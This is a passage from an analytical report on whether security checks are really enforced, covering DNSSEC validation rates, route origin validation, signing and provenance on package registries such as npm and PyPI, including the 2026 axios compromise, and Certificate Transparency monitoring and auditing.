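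*Closed* resolvers, which serve only their own network's customers, did better, at 37.4% of those that signalled support, but this figure rests on weaker evidence. To reach them, Nosyk and colleagues had to forge the sender's address so that a query seemed to come from inside the network. The replies went to the forged address, so the researchers couldn't see whether a resolver returned an error and instead checked whether it fetched the keys needed for validation. Fetching keys is a better clue than the request flag, because only about 2% of the open resolvers that failed the test had fetched any. The method was right for 91% of the 123 closed resolvers whose real answers the researchers could check.

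APNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, counts users rather than resolvers, because counting resolvers gives a small office server the same weight as one with a million customers. According to its *How we measure* (2023), APNIC places online advertisements containing a small script 15 to 20 million times a day. The script makes the user's browser try to fetch one item from a validly signed domain and one from an invalidly signed domain. APNIC counts a user as protected if the browser fetches only the first item and APNIC's servers also receive requests for the keys. It then weights the results by the number of internet users in each country.

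This method detects a way of failing open that testing resolvers individually would miss. Many devices have a list of resolvers. If the first finds a bad signature and returns an error, the device usually tries the next. If that one doesn't validate signatures, the device gets the forged address. APNIC classes users with this mix of resolvers as partially validating.

*Towards an Industry Best Practice for DNSSEC Automation*, a post on APNIC's blog (Jantzen and Thomassen, 2026), reports that the worldwide DNSSEC validation rate reached 36% in 2025. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, put the rate among users in EU countries at 47.5% in the third quarter of 2024. Decisions by a few operators account for much of the change over time. SIDN's *Half of all Dutch internet users now have DNSSEC-validating resolvers* reported that the global rate had doubled in two years to more than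 25%, mainly because a few large Asian internet providers had switched validation on.

The lowest published figure, 0.54%, comes from Cloudflare Radar, a public statistics service that counts queries to Cloudflare's large public resolver, 1.1.1.1. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) extracted Radar's numbers for September 2026. Only 10.4% of queries were for signed domains, 10.1% came from clients that asked for DNSSEC data, and 0.54% counted as secure "end to end".

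TechnologyChecker misreads the 0.54% as the share of queries that were validated. Cloudflare defines it as the share in which the domain was signed and the client either used an encrypted connection to the resolver or asked for DNSSEC data. The figure concerns protection of the answer all the way to the user's device. *Some TXT about, and A PTR to, new DNS insights*, by Belson, Rodrigues and colleagues, explains that the resolver itself validates by default and withholds invalid answers unless a client has told it not to check. A customer who has never heard of DNSSEC still gets that protection, though someone between the resolver and the customer could tamper with an unencrypted answer.

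| Source | Figure | Share of what | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues, early 2017 | 12% | Testable resolvers that request signatures | Rejecting bad signatures |
| Nosyk and colleagues, open resolvers | Under 18% | Open IPv4 resolvers that signal support | Rejecting six kinds of faulty domain |
| Nosyk and colleagues, closed resolvers | 37.4% | Closed IPv4 resolvers that signal support | Fetching the keys needed to validate |
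| Jantzen and Thomassen, 2025 | 36% | Internet users | Being unable to reach a badly signed domain |
| TechnologyChecker, September 2026 | 0.54% | Queries to Cloudflare's resolver | A signed domain, plus encryption or a request for DNSSEC data |

APNIC's measure is the best of these for estimating how many people a validating resolver protects from a forged answer, but it shows what would happen if every domain were signed. Suppose that 36% of all lookups go through validating resolvers and that, as at Cloudflare, about 10% are for signed domains. If the two are unrelated, validation covers just under 4% of lookups. That figure is closer to the share of all relied-on answers that are checked, though Cloudflare's customers may not be typical. Most of the shortfall comes from domain owners who haven't signed their domains.

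### Signed authorisations for internet routes

Even with the right address, data can go to the wrong place. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Each announces to its neighbours the blocks of addresses it can deliver to, and the neighbours pass the announcements on. In the original design, networks accepted these announcements without checking them. In 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a route for some of YouTube's addresses. The announcement spread to other networks, and much of the world lost access to YouTube.

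The holder of a block of addresses can now publish a *route origin authorisation* (ROA), a signed statement of which network may announce the block and how small a piece of it that network may announce separately. A network that practises *route origin validation* compares incoming announcements with the published ROAs. An announcement is valid if it matches a ROA, invalid if ROAs cover its addresses but none matches, and "not found" if no ROA covers them. The network should drop invalid routes. It normally accepts those that are not found, because otherwise it would lose contact with everyone who hasn't published a ROA.

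To test whether networks reject invalid routes, researchers announce one, or find one already in circulation, and see which networks still send traffic along it. Estimates vary a good deal. In *RoVista* (2023), Li, Lin and colleagues used existing invalid routes and inferred from packet counters on machines in more than 28,000 networks whether data could reach the addresses behind those routes. They found that only 12.3% of the networks were fully protected, but 63.8% got at least some benefit from validation. In *Keep Your Friends Close, but Your Routeservers Closer*, also published in 2023, Hlavacek, Shulman and colleagues concluded that more than 27% of networks were dropping invalid routes.

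The more recent *Routing security in APAC* (APNIC, 2026) reports a similar figure, with 26.6% of its measuring points worldwide supporting validation. This is much smaller than the share of addresses covered by ROAs. Support is 61.3% in the region that includes the United States and Canada, 35.3% in the region that includes Europe, and 13.2% in Asia and the Pacific.

Part of the disagreement arises because a network can be protected without checking anything itself. Suppose a small provider gets all its routes from one large carrier. If the carrier drops an invalid route, the small provider never receives it, and a test from inside the small provider's network will find it safe. A carrier with 500 such customers protects all 500 by checking once. APNIC notes that a country's measured rate can rise quickly when a few major carriers start filtering.

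Conversely, a provider can validate routes correctly and still have its customers' data reach an attacker. Suppose a bank's network announces a block of 1,024 addresses, and an attacker announces 256 of them. Routers prefer the more specific announcement, but a provider that validates will drop the attacker's route and keep the bank's route for the whole block. If that route runs through a carrier that doesn't validate, the carrier will still have the attacker's route and will use it for data sent to any of those 256 addresses. The provider would therefore pass a study that tests whether networks drop invalid routes, but fail one that traces where the data goes.

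How much route checking helps depends heavily on which networks do it. Hlavacek and colleagues found that filtering by the largest carriers greatly limits how far a false route can spread, while filtering at exchange points, where networks meet to swap traffic, has only a local effect. They also found that the carriers have a commercial reason to filter, since they lose customers' traffic when somebody else attracts it with a false route. This is better than the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone waits for someone else, because the networks whose checks protect the most people also benefit from checking.

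Relying on a few large carriers is risky because a mistake at one affects everybody downstream. However thorough the checking, route origin validation confirms only which network a route claims to start from. An attacker can therefore announce a false path that ends with the bank's real network, and the announcement will pass as valid.

### From failed tests to actual harm

To exploit an app that accepts bad certificates, an attacker has to get between the app and its server, for example by running a public wireless network, and present one. The attacker also has to want what the app is sending. Yang and colleagues carried out all their attacks in a laboratory, on their own equipment, so their 22% is the share of apps that would have been vulnerable to such an attacker. The share that ever faced one may be very different. The researchers in the Australian case also showed only that an intruder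 could have changed votes.

Passing a test is also limited evidence. A program that rejects an expired certificate may accept one for the wrong server, and Chung and colleagues point out that browsers pass different subsets of the validation tests for web certificates. These tests can't detect a certificate that an authority issued to the wrong person, so public certificate logs are used for that. Results also go out of date quickly. A provider that switches on validation can change the figure for millions of people in a day, and an app's next update can remove its checks.

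Records of real rejections are hard to interpret, so they do not easily fill the gap between tests and harm. In September 2026, according to TechnologyChecker, Cloudflare's resolver classed 0.065% of queries as having invalid DNSSEC data, or about one for every 160 that it classed as secure. Some of these failures may have been caused by attacks, but many were probably caused by domain owners' mistakes, since Chung and colleagues found that 0.6% of signed domains were publishing incorrect signatures.

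Such mistakes help explain why so many resolvers request signatures but don't enforce them. When a domain owner lets a signature expire, an operator whose resolver checks signatures gets complaints from customers who can't reach the site, while customers of resolvers that don't check notice nothing.

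## Usage records: signed software that installers do not verify

An invalid-artifact test shows what a program would do with a forgery, but not how often people use the program with its checks switched on. Researchers need usage records to learn that, and some of the best come from package registries, where programmers download each other's code.

npm distributes JavaScript packages, PyPI distributes Python and Maven Central distributes Java. Docker Hub carries container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, and Hugging Face carries AI models. To add a package to a project, a programmer types a short command, and an installer program fetches the package along with its *dependencies*, the other packages it needs. A project can easily end up with more packages than anyone could inspect. An example in npm's documentation has 1,640.

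### What an installer would have to check

*Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) describes the traditional arrangement, in which a software author uploads a package with its signature and publishes the public key. The user's installer must then fetch all three and verify the signature.

An installer also has to know whose key to expect. *GnuPG signatures on PyPI* (Finney, 2017) quotes a 2016 message in which Donald Stufft, one of PyPI's administrators, explained the difficulty. A valid signature from Stufft on somebody else's package should count for no more than an invalid one, because Stufft has no right to release that package. But GPG, the signing program that package authors on PyPI used, only separated trusted keys from untrusted ones and had no record of which packages each person could sign.

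Some registries avoid this problem by signing packages themselves. The installer then needs only the registry's key, but Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues point out in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) that it can no longer detect tampering by the registry. npm signs every release this way, but checking the signatures requires a separate command, introduced in GitHub's *A new npm `audit signatures` command to verify npm package integrity* (2022).

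The user has to install the packages before running that command. For years, npm automatically ran a package's scripts during installation, so a malicious package could act before anyone had checked its signature. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that npm would stop running dependencies' scripts by default. Version 12 came out on 8 July 2026, according to a blog post by Robert.

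Some installers do verify signatures by default. Debian, a version of Linux, signs the index of its package collection, and its installer checks that signature. This is easier for Debian than for npm or PyPI because Debian runs the collection itself, so the installer needs only a few keys, which come with the operating system.

### Docker Content Trust

Docker launched a signing system called Content Trust around 2015. Publishers could sign their images, and users could turn on a setting that made Docker's software reject any image without a valid signature. The setting was off by default.

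When it announced the system's retirement in July 2025, Docker (2025) reported that fewer than 0.05% of image downloads from Docker Hub used it. Usage had declined significantly in recent years, but Docker gave no earlier figures.

The denominator is all downloads, including those of unsigned images. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that publishers had signed only 1.0% of the image versions added to Docker Hub in 2023. If signed versions also received 1% of the downloads, users checked up to 5% of those downloads. The true figure is probably much lower, since Docker had signed its own Official Images, which are very popular.

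The 0.05% isn't a share of people or companies. Automated systems do much of the downloading, so one large company could noticeably change the rate by changing a setting. The count also omits anyone who verified images with a different tool.

The retirement was also an accidental invalid-artifact test. The oldest certificates behind the Official Images' signatures began to expire on 8 August 2025, and Docker warned that downloads would start to fail for users who had the setting on. For those users the check was real and failed closed, and Docker advised them to switch it off. The vast majority of users had never switched it on and could keep downloading images as before.

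### PyPI's unusable keys

PyPI accepted authors' signatures for many years but did little with them. Stufft wrote in the 2016 message that he knew of only one tool that verified them, a Debian program called uscan, and he doubted that ordinary users were using the keys at all. PyPI stopped showing the signatures on its web pages in 2018 and began ignoring new ones in May 2023.

Stufft's *Removing PGP from PyPI* reports that package authors uploaded about 50,000 signatures from 1,069 different keys in the three years before the review. About 30% of those keys were missing from the major public key servers, where a verifier would look for them. Nearly half of the others could not be used for verification either, for example because they had expired or had no valid link to an identity. That left 36% of the keys usable. Even if all 50,000 signatures had come from those keys, they would have covered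 only 0.3% of the files.

These figures show how few signatures anyone could have checked, but the review didn't measure how many people tried. The frequent claim that nobody checked is an inference. People who regularly verified signatures would have run into the bad keys and presumably complained, but PyPI received almost no complaints, even after it dropped the feature.

The inference is reasonable for ordinary users but weaker for specialists. Someone who had collected the keys of a few trusted authors would have had no reason to complain until PyPI dropped signature support in 2023. In a forum thread on the decision, *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, one participant argued that use was low partly because PyPI's administrators had hinted for years that they would remove the feature. The OpenStack community, which makes software for running data centres, had responded by publishing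 its signatures on a separate site. Linux distributors used them to check that nobody had altered the packages they got from PyPI. PyPI's records would not include those checks or the users they protected.

### What gets authors to sign properly

Schorlemmer and colleagues compared four registries with different rules, using packages from 2015 to 2023. They counted the signatures and then tested whether they were valid.

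| Registry | Policy on signing | Artifacts signed, 2023 | Signatures valid, 2015–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Required since 2005 | 97.1% | 68.5% |
| Docker Hub | Optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Optional, discouraged from 2018, ended in 2023 | 0.2% | 50.2% |
| Hugging Face | None | 0.1% | 20.2% |

Requiring signatures evidently produces a lot of them, but nearly a third of Maven Central's were not valid when the researchers tested them. Docker Hub had few signatures and no bad ones, because its tool created and stored the keys and blocked uploads with faulty signatures. The researchers concluded that mandates increase the number of signatures and dedicated tools improve their quality. They couldn't assign package authors to registries at random, so other differences between the Java and Docker communities may explain part of the gap. But a change over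 time is also consistent with their conclusion, since signing on PyPI fell after the registry removed signatures from its pages.

Neither the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders used a software supplier's updates to reach its customers, nor the government guidance that followed made a discernible difference to signing on any of the registries. The main obstacle seems to be getting started. Outside Maven Central, authors were about 40 times as likely to sign an artifact if they had already signed an earlier one from the same package.

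Problems with keys caused over 99% of the signature failures on Maven Central and PyPI in 2023. Many keys had expired after the author signed with them, which is fairly harmless. But among the Maven Central artifacts whose keys had expired, 16.8% carried signatures made after the expiry date. An installer that enforced signatures would have rejected these on the day they appeared, and the author would soon have heard about it. This went on for years, which suggests that few installers enforced signatures.

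On Hugging Face, a signature covers one change to a model's files, so the same model can contain both signed and unsigned changes. Developers made 2.02 million changes in 2023 and signed about 1,240 of them, and 296 of those signatures were valid. Hugging Face displayed the result of its own check on each signature but did not publish the signers' keys, and it declined to give the researchers access to them. Outsiders therefore had to trust Hugging Face's result, which largely defeats the purpose of a signature.

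### Signatures without long-lived keys

Since 2023, npm and PyPI have moved to a system that does not use authors' keys. Many projects now publish from an automated workflow, which builds the package from source on a service such as GitHub Actions and uploads it. A project can register its workflow with the registry as a *trusted publisher*, and the workflow then authenticates without a maintainer's password or token.

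The workflow can also attach a provenance attestation. A service called Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for the signature, naming the repository and workflow that produced the package. Nobody has to look after a private key or find a public one, which avoids most of the faults that ruined PyPI's old signatures. npm's website shows a green tick on packages that have an attestation, but to verify one, users have to run the same separate command as before, according to npm's *Viewing package provenance*.

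Estimates of how many packages have attestations vary widely. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) examined the latest release of every package on four registries, including npm and PyPI, and found attestations on 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found them on 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones, but counted only packages with at least four releases since April 2024, which excludes the many abandoned packages. The higher figures are a better guide to what an active project is likely to install.

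A verifier can check whether a package came from the source code its attestation names by rebuilding it from that source and comparing the result with the published package. Solarin and colleagues automated this check for packages from all four registries. When a rebuild finished, it matched the published package in roughly 53% to 87% of cases, ignoring differences in documentation and other material that doesn't run. Between 14.7% and 42.4% of packages had no valid link to their source code, so a verifier could not have rebuilt them.

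### The axios compromise

Axios is a JavaScript package for fetching data over the web, and about 174,000 other npm packages depend on it. On 31 March 2026, an attacker who had taken over the lead maintainer's account published two malicious versions, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4.

Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) compared the public record for axios 1.14.1 with the record for the previous version, 1.14.0. The 1.14.0 record listed a trusted publisher, the project's GitHub workflow. From the start, the 1.14.1 record lacked that entry, because the attacker had published directly from the stolen account, and it showed a different email address for the maintainer. Any installer could have requested both records and detected these differences, but npm's default install didn't compare them. Checking npm's own signature wouldn't have helped, since the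 registry signs whatever an account holder uploads.

The malicious axios 1.14.1 went out at 00:21 UTC, and anyone who installed axios without specifying a version received it. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces the maintainer's timeline, which puts the first outside detections at around 01:00. Users filed public warnings, but the attacker still controlled the maintainer's account and deleted them. npm removed both malicious versions about three hours after the first one appeared.

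One of the installers that fetched 1.14.1 belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says that an automated workflow downloaded and ran this version while preparing the company's Mac apps for release. The workflow had access to the certificate OpenAI uses to sign ChatGPT Desktop, Codex and other apps so that customers can tell they are genuine. OpenAI concluded that the attacker had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway and told Mac users to update their apps by 8 May. It found no evidence that anyone had altered its software or accessed user data.

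OpenAI traced the problem to two settings. The workflow referred to one component by a movable label instead of a fixed version, and it had no minimum age for new packages. So the process that produced signatures for OpenAI's customers was running code that nobody had checked.

OpenAI then began introducing a minimum package age and software to validate provenance. A second attack, on a family of packages called TanStack, reached two employees' machines that didn't yet have the new settings. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), those settings would have prevented the download. It would probably have been the minimum age that blocked it, because checking provenance wouldn't have worked. The attacker had hijacked the project's real release process, so all 84 malicious TanStack packages had valid attestations that named the right repository and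 workflow, according to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026).

### What checking would have cost and caught

Before the axios attack, pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, could already compare each release with earlier ones, using an optional policy added in November 2025. The policy ranks releases from a trusted publisher highest, those with only provenance second and those with no evidence last. When it is on, pnpm blocks any release that ranks below the best of the package's earlier releases.

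In September 2026, Santos-Grueiro measured how often this policy blocks installation by trying to install the latest versions of 1,000 popular npm packages and 997 recently updated ones. The policy blocked 1.6% of the popular packages and 7.6% of the recently updated ones, in most cases because of a dependency, not the package itself.

One release, version 6.3.1 of semver, caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. Semver compares version numbers and is downloaded about a billion times a week. In June 2023, its maintainers released version 7.5.2 with provenance to fix a security flaw. A month later they published the same fix by hand as version 6.3.1, for projects still using the older 6.x series. Because 6.3.1 came out after 7.5.2 and had weaker evidence, pnpm rejects this security fix as a "possible package takeover".

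Users deal with this by making exceptions. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public code repositories with the policy switched on. Of these, 994 exempt semver 6.3.1 by name, which is sensible. Another 290 repositories exempt whole packages, so the policy gives them no protection for those packages.

pnpm could avoid the semver problem by comparing releases only within the same series. That would also have let in axios 0.30.4, since the maintainers' own 0.30.3 had no evidence of a trusted workflow either. An attack and a hand-made fix for an old version can look identical in the registry's records.

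Checking the signer's exact identity would cause many more false alarms. Santos-Grueiro tested a rule that raises an alert whenever the identity in a package's certificate changes. The rule would have flagged 75.8% of packages with at least two such signatures, mostly because the certificate includes the source code's branch or version label, which changes in normal use. Ignoring that label cut the share to 13.9%.

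The policy can flag an attack only if the package had stronger evidence beforehand. Among 1,654 npm packages that attackers have compromised since April 2023, only 17.5% did. That estimate is very uncertain (6.5% to 43.9%) because a few large attacks account for many of the packages.

Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 attacks with stolen credentials, ten on npm and two on PyPI, involving 41 malicious releases. The policy, or the same rule applied to PyPI's attestations, would have flagged 17 of the releases, including both axios releases. But the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 through by adding evidence. For 13 of them, the attacker could have attached provenance from their own repository, because pnpm checks whether provenance exists but not which repository it names. For the two axios releases, the attacker controlled the account and could have registered a different trusted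 publisher. Attackers have had little reason to add such evidence so far, because hardly anyone was checking for it.

### Waiting a day

A much cruder rule, refusing any release less than a day old, would have done better. The 41 reconstructed malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, so an installer following this rule would have avoided 36 of them without checking any evidence. The policy would have flagged the other five, but an attacker could have evaded it each time.

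| Rule | Malicious releases kept out, of 41 | If attackers had added all the evidence they could |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm's policy | 17 | 2 |
| One-day delay | 36 | 36 |
| Seven-day delay | 40 | 40 |
| pnpm's policy and one-day delay | 41 | 36 |

The delay also makes urgent security fixes arrive a day late, unless the user makes an exception. It only helps if somebody else finds the malicious release during that day, much as in the volunteer's dilemma. If everyone waited, the attacks that victims discover by noticing something odd would be found later. Security companies reduce this problem because they can scan new releases without waiting for victims. An attacker could also try to stay hidden for longer than a day, so the 36 may be an optimistic guide to future attacks.

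Package managers are making delays on new releases the default faster than they are making evidence checks the default. pnpm has applied a one-day delay since April 2026, though it still installs a newer release if no older one fits the request. npm has offered a delay since February 2026 but leaves it off by default. pnpm's policy on evidence is still optional.

### The case for signing anyway

Kalu and Davis argue that, despite this evidence, registries should not give up on signatures to concentrate on guarding accounts and removing malware quickly, because a registry cannot protect copies held elsewhere. Companies keep local copies of packages, volunteers run mirror sites, and some organisations carry software on removable drives into networks with no internet connection. A signature travels with the file, so the recipient can still check who made it and whether anyone has changed it.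 A checksum, which is the file's digest, shows only that the file matches a number on a list.

This argument is strongest for recipients who check signatures, like the Linux distributors who verified OpenStack's. Signing is much less useful to a company that copies packages from a mirror and never checks a signature. Investigators can still use the records after an attack to work out what happened. For example, Datadog used the missing trusted-publisher entry to trace how the malicious axios release had reached npm.

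Registries can also act on this kind of evidence before a package reaches anyone. npm and crates.io, the registry for the Rust language, let a project refuse any upload that uses a token instead of its registered workflow. Santos-Grueiro calculates that this setting would have stopped the 20 of the 41 reconstructed releases that attackers published with only a stolen token. It would not have stopped the other 21, in which attackers had taken over a maintainer's whole account.

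## Public certificate logs and who watches them

Unlike npm's installer, the major web browsers check by default, and they refuse a website certificate without evidence that a public log has accepted it. But somebody still has to read the log to find certificates that were wrongly issued.

The public log system, Certificate Transparency, was partly a response to a 2011 break-in at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar, in which intruders used the company's keys to issue hundreds of certificates.

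### From issuance to alert

An authority first draws up a precertificate, which has the same contents as the planned certificate, but browsers won't accept it. The authority sends the precertificate to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a set period, typically 24 hours. The authority copies the timestamps into the final certificate and signs it.

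The browser checks the timestamps when it connects to the site. In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, Treitz and Künnemann (2026) found that all the major browsers enforce this rule. Chrome, Firefox and Safari each trust only seven or eight logs and require timestamps from at least two.

When a certificate fails this check, the browser rejects it. *CAs Are Issuing Broken Certificates Again* describes a week in which 16 certificate authorities mishandled a routine switch to new logs and issued certificates that some or all mainstream browsers rejected.

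The browser doesn't check with the log that the certificate is there, because that would slow the connection and reveal to the log's operator which site the user is visiting. It also can't determine whether the site's owner wanted the certificate, so others have to make both checks.

| Step | Who does it | Automatic? |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the certificate to logs | Authority | Yes |
| Return a signed timestamp | Log | Yes |
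| Reject certificates with too few timestamps | Browser | Yes |
| Confirm that the log kept its promise | Auditor | For a small sample of Chrome connections |
| Search the logs for a domain's certificates | Monitor | Only if someone runs a monitor or subscribes to one |
| Decide whether a certificate is authorised, and complain if not | Domain owner | No |

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

A device that connects to Cloudflare's DNS resolver, 1.1.1.1, over an encrypted channel needs a certificate to confirm that it has reached the real one. The device can't look up a domain name before it has a resolver, so the certificate has to contain the resolver's numerical address. Someone who had a false certificate for 1.1.1.1 and could intercept traffic between the device and Cloudflare could pose as the resolver and return false addresses.

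Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve such certificates without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said an error had occurred in entering the IP addresses while it was testing its systems. All twelve certificates were in public logs, and they looked odd because most of the other domain names in them didn't exist and at least one certificate named a fictional company, TEST D.D.

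Each certificate was due to last a year. Fina revoked five within 33 minutes and another four after 19 to 42 days. The other three were still in force on 1 September 2025, when someone posted about the problem on the forum Hacker News.

Cloudflare didn't notice the forum post. On 2 and 3 September it received two reports through its vulnerability reporting programme, and its staff misrouted both. It began to investigate only after a message to a public mailing list on 3 September, more than two days after the post. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning.

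The danger was limited because Android, Apple, Mozilla and Chrome didn't trust Fina by default. Microsoft did, so some Windows software might have accepted the certificates. Fina said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare couldn't verify this. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, but said it probably wouldn't see an attacker positioned between a user and the resolver. Its finding is stronger evidence against attacks that reroute traffic across the internet, because those leave public traces and Cloudflare found none.

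Cloudflare was unusually well placed to catch this. It operates certificate logs, and it also runs a monitor that alerts customers to new certificates for their domains. It gave three reasons for missing these:

- Its system didn't send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses.
- It hadn't filtered its alerts well enough, and it had too many certificates for staff to review by hand.
- Because the alerts were so noisy, it hadn't switched them on for all its own domains.

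It promised to fix all three, revise how it sorts incoming reports, and build a better tool for searching logged certificates.

Customers had the same trouble with noise. Yang and Nakarikanti write in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* that Cloudflare's alerts are now on for more than 650,000 domains. The alerts used to include every certificate that Cloudflare itself obtained for a customer, and some of these renew six times a year. One customer turned the alerts off everywhere and said, "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end." By 2029, when the maximum lifetime falls to 47 days, every certificate will need renewing about eight times a year.

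In 2026 Cloudflare began filtering out these routine alerts. Its alerting system often found a precertificate in a log before its ordering system had received the finished certificate, so the alerting system couldn't tell in time that Cloudflare had ordered it. Cloudflare now records a hash of the public key when it creates the key, before it orders the certificate. If the key in a logged certificate matches a recorded hash, the customer gets no email. A certificate like Fina's would contain an unknown key, so it would not be filtered out. But the filter would hide a certificate that an intruder ordered through Cloudflare's own system.

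The figure of 650,000 counts domains with alerts switched on. It doesn't show how many owners read them.

### How much of the log a monitor shows

Even an attentive owner depends on the monitor to find the right certificates, because few owners can read the logs themselves. Li, Lin and colleagues calculated in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (2019) that the smallest adequate set of logs grew by about 28 GB a day in the second half of 2018.

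One study searched five public monitors for certificates belonging to the 1,000 most popular websites. Nobody has a complete list of these certificates, so the study compared each monitor's results with the combined results of all five. The best monitor missed 12.6% of the certificates and the worst missed 52.3%. For sites ranked between 500,000 and a million, the monitors missed only 0.2% to 6.7%.

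In *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise daily for 52 days in early 2020, with six monitors and about 4,000 domains. They collected 964,050 different certificates. Their counts give the following shares.

| Monitor | Certificates missing at least once | Certificates missing every time |
|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | 0% |
| Google | 9.9% | 2.1% |
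| Censys | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| SSLMate | 32.2% | 0% |
| Entrust | 64.5% | 53.7% |
| Facebook | 65.7% | 39.9% |

Most of SSLMate's gaps came from failed searches for two large domains, and the user saw an error message. All of crt.sh's gaps were delays of up to six days. Entrust returned at most 5,000 results per search, and this limit accounted for three quarters of its missing certificates, all of which belonged to 22 domains. These services therefore served owners of small websites much better than the percentages suggest.

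Delays still matter, because an attacker can use a certificate before the monitor shows it. Some of the faults would also have let an attacker hide a certificate. Entrust's search was case-sensitive, but browsers ignore case in domain names. An attacker with a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" could have impersonated Facebook without the certificate appearing in a search for "www.facebook.com". Zhang, Guo and colleagues found that unusual characters can mislead some monitors in a similar way (*Analyzing Compliance and Complications of Integrating Internationalized X.509 Certificates*, 2025).

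Andrew Ayer, SSLMate's founder, disputes the earlier research. In a reply in Kimura's *Reliability of Monitors* (2023), an online discussion, he said the researchers had read only the first page of multi-page results and counted certificates that browsers would reject anyway. He also said they could not produce one valid certificate that was actually missing from SSLMate's service. Ayer has a commercial interest in the matter, but the 2020 data support his last point, since SSLMate eventually returned everything and Sun and colleagues found no bugs in it.

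Even if the objection is right, it doesn't explain the faults in the other monitors. Google confirmed and fixed one fault. Facebook fixed another but then limited its results to the oldest 10,000, so a search for microsoft.com returned only expired certificates. Both studies are old, however, and they tested search services rather than the accuracy of email alerts, which is where Cloudflare failed.

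Sun and colleagues propose "watchers", programs that put the same question to several monitors and compare the answers. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (Dahlberg and Pulls, 2017) instead proposes that each monitor prove it has left nothing out. The log would sort each new batch of certificates by domain name, with the parts of the name reversed so that everything under example.com formed one unbroken run. It would then build a small Merkle tree from the sorted list and sign the root hash. A monitor could prove its answer complete by showing the whole run and the entries on either side. The scheme needs a feature of version 2 of Certificate Transparency, and Treitz knows of no browser or log that has adopted that version.

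### How browsers audit the logs

A dishonest operator or a faulty log could sign a timestamp for a certificate without ever adding it to the log. Browsers would accept the certificate, but monitors would never see it.

To address this, Google has Chrome report some of the timestamps it receives. The reporting began in 2021 with users who had chosen the browser's enhanced security setting. In *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, DeBlasio (2021) announced plans to extend it to everyone who hadn't opted out of Chrome's Safe Browsing protection. Treitz still describes auditing as opt-in, but according to Chromium's source code, the lookup is on by default.

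DeBlasio described Chrome's default procedure in 2023, in a discussion begun by Wang's *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* (2022). Chrome picks a small share of connections and checks one timestamp from each with Google, in a way meant to hide which site the user visited. If a timestamp that should be in Google's records is missing, Chrome sends Google the certificate and the site's name.

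Chrome samples one connection in 10,000 for auditing, as Chrome's Chris Thompson confirmed in reply to Lehmkuhl (2024), in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*. Thompson expects most users to make few audits or none. If Chrome samples connections independently, an unlogged certificate used on one connection has a 0.01% chance of being sampled. The chance rises to about 10% over 1,000 connections, 63% over 10,000 and 99% over about 46,000.

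Auditing has caught at least one real failure, when a log called Sabre 2025h1 didn't add certificates in time. DeBlasio told Lehmkuhl that auditing works for such unintended misbehaviour but isn't effective against a targeted attack. More frequent audits would reveal more about what people browse. Lehmkuhl estimated that Google could often narrow a query down to about two likely sites, because most visits go to popular sites.

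Google nevertheless trusted the system enough to relax another safeguard. Chrome used to require every certificate to be in at least one log run by Google. *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) reports that Chrome dropped this rule from April 2022, after introducing auditing.

None of this would have exposed Fina's certificates. Auditing tests whether a log has kept its promise, and the logs had published all twelve.

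### A monitor that does nothing

Treitz's paper examines what Certificate Transparency can guarantee if some participants are dishonest. It defines *accountability* strictly. When a browser accepts a certificate with false contents, the available evidence must identify every party whose misconduct caused this, and must not implicate anyone innocent. So if the evidence in an accountable system identifies nobody, no browser should have accepted a false certificate.

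The researchers described the authorities, logs, monitors and browsers in formal rules and gave these to Tamarin, a program that either proves a property or looks for a sequence of events that violates it. They assumed that nobody can break the cryptography and that the monitor can identify which certificates the domain owner has authorised.

If the logs and the monitor are honest, the system correctly blames a dishonest certificate authority. This guarantee fails if a log may also be dishonest, because the log can hide a certificate from the monitor. Auditing restores the guarantee for certificates that browsers send to an honest monitor, since the monitor no longer has to find them in the log.

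Tamarin then found a counterexample in which the monitor is dishonest. An authority issues a rogue certificate, a browser accepts it, and the monitor receives a copy but tells neither the domain owner nor anyone else. An attack has taken place, but the evidence implicates no one. Outsiders can't blame the monitor because they can't tell whether it ignored the certificate or never received it.

Under the researchers' remedy, the monitor would give the browser a signed receipt confirming that it had seen a particular state of the log, and the browser could refuse to continue without one. If the domain owner later found a rogue certificate in use, the receipt would show that the monitor had failed to act. Treitz presents this as a demonstration that monitors can be made accountable, not as a worked-out proposal. The remedy also relies on the owner discovering the certificate some other way.

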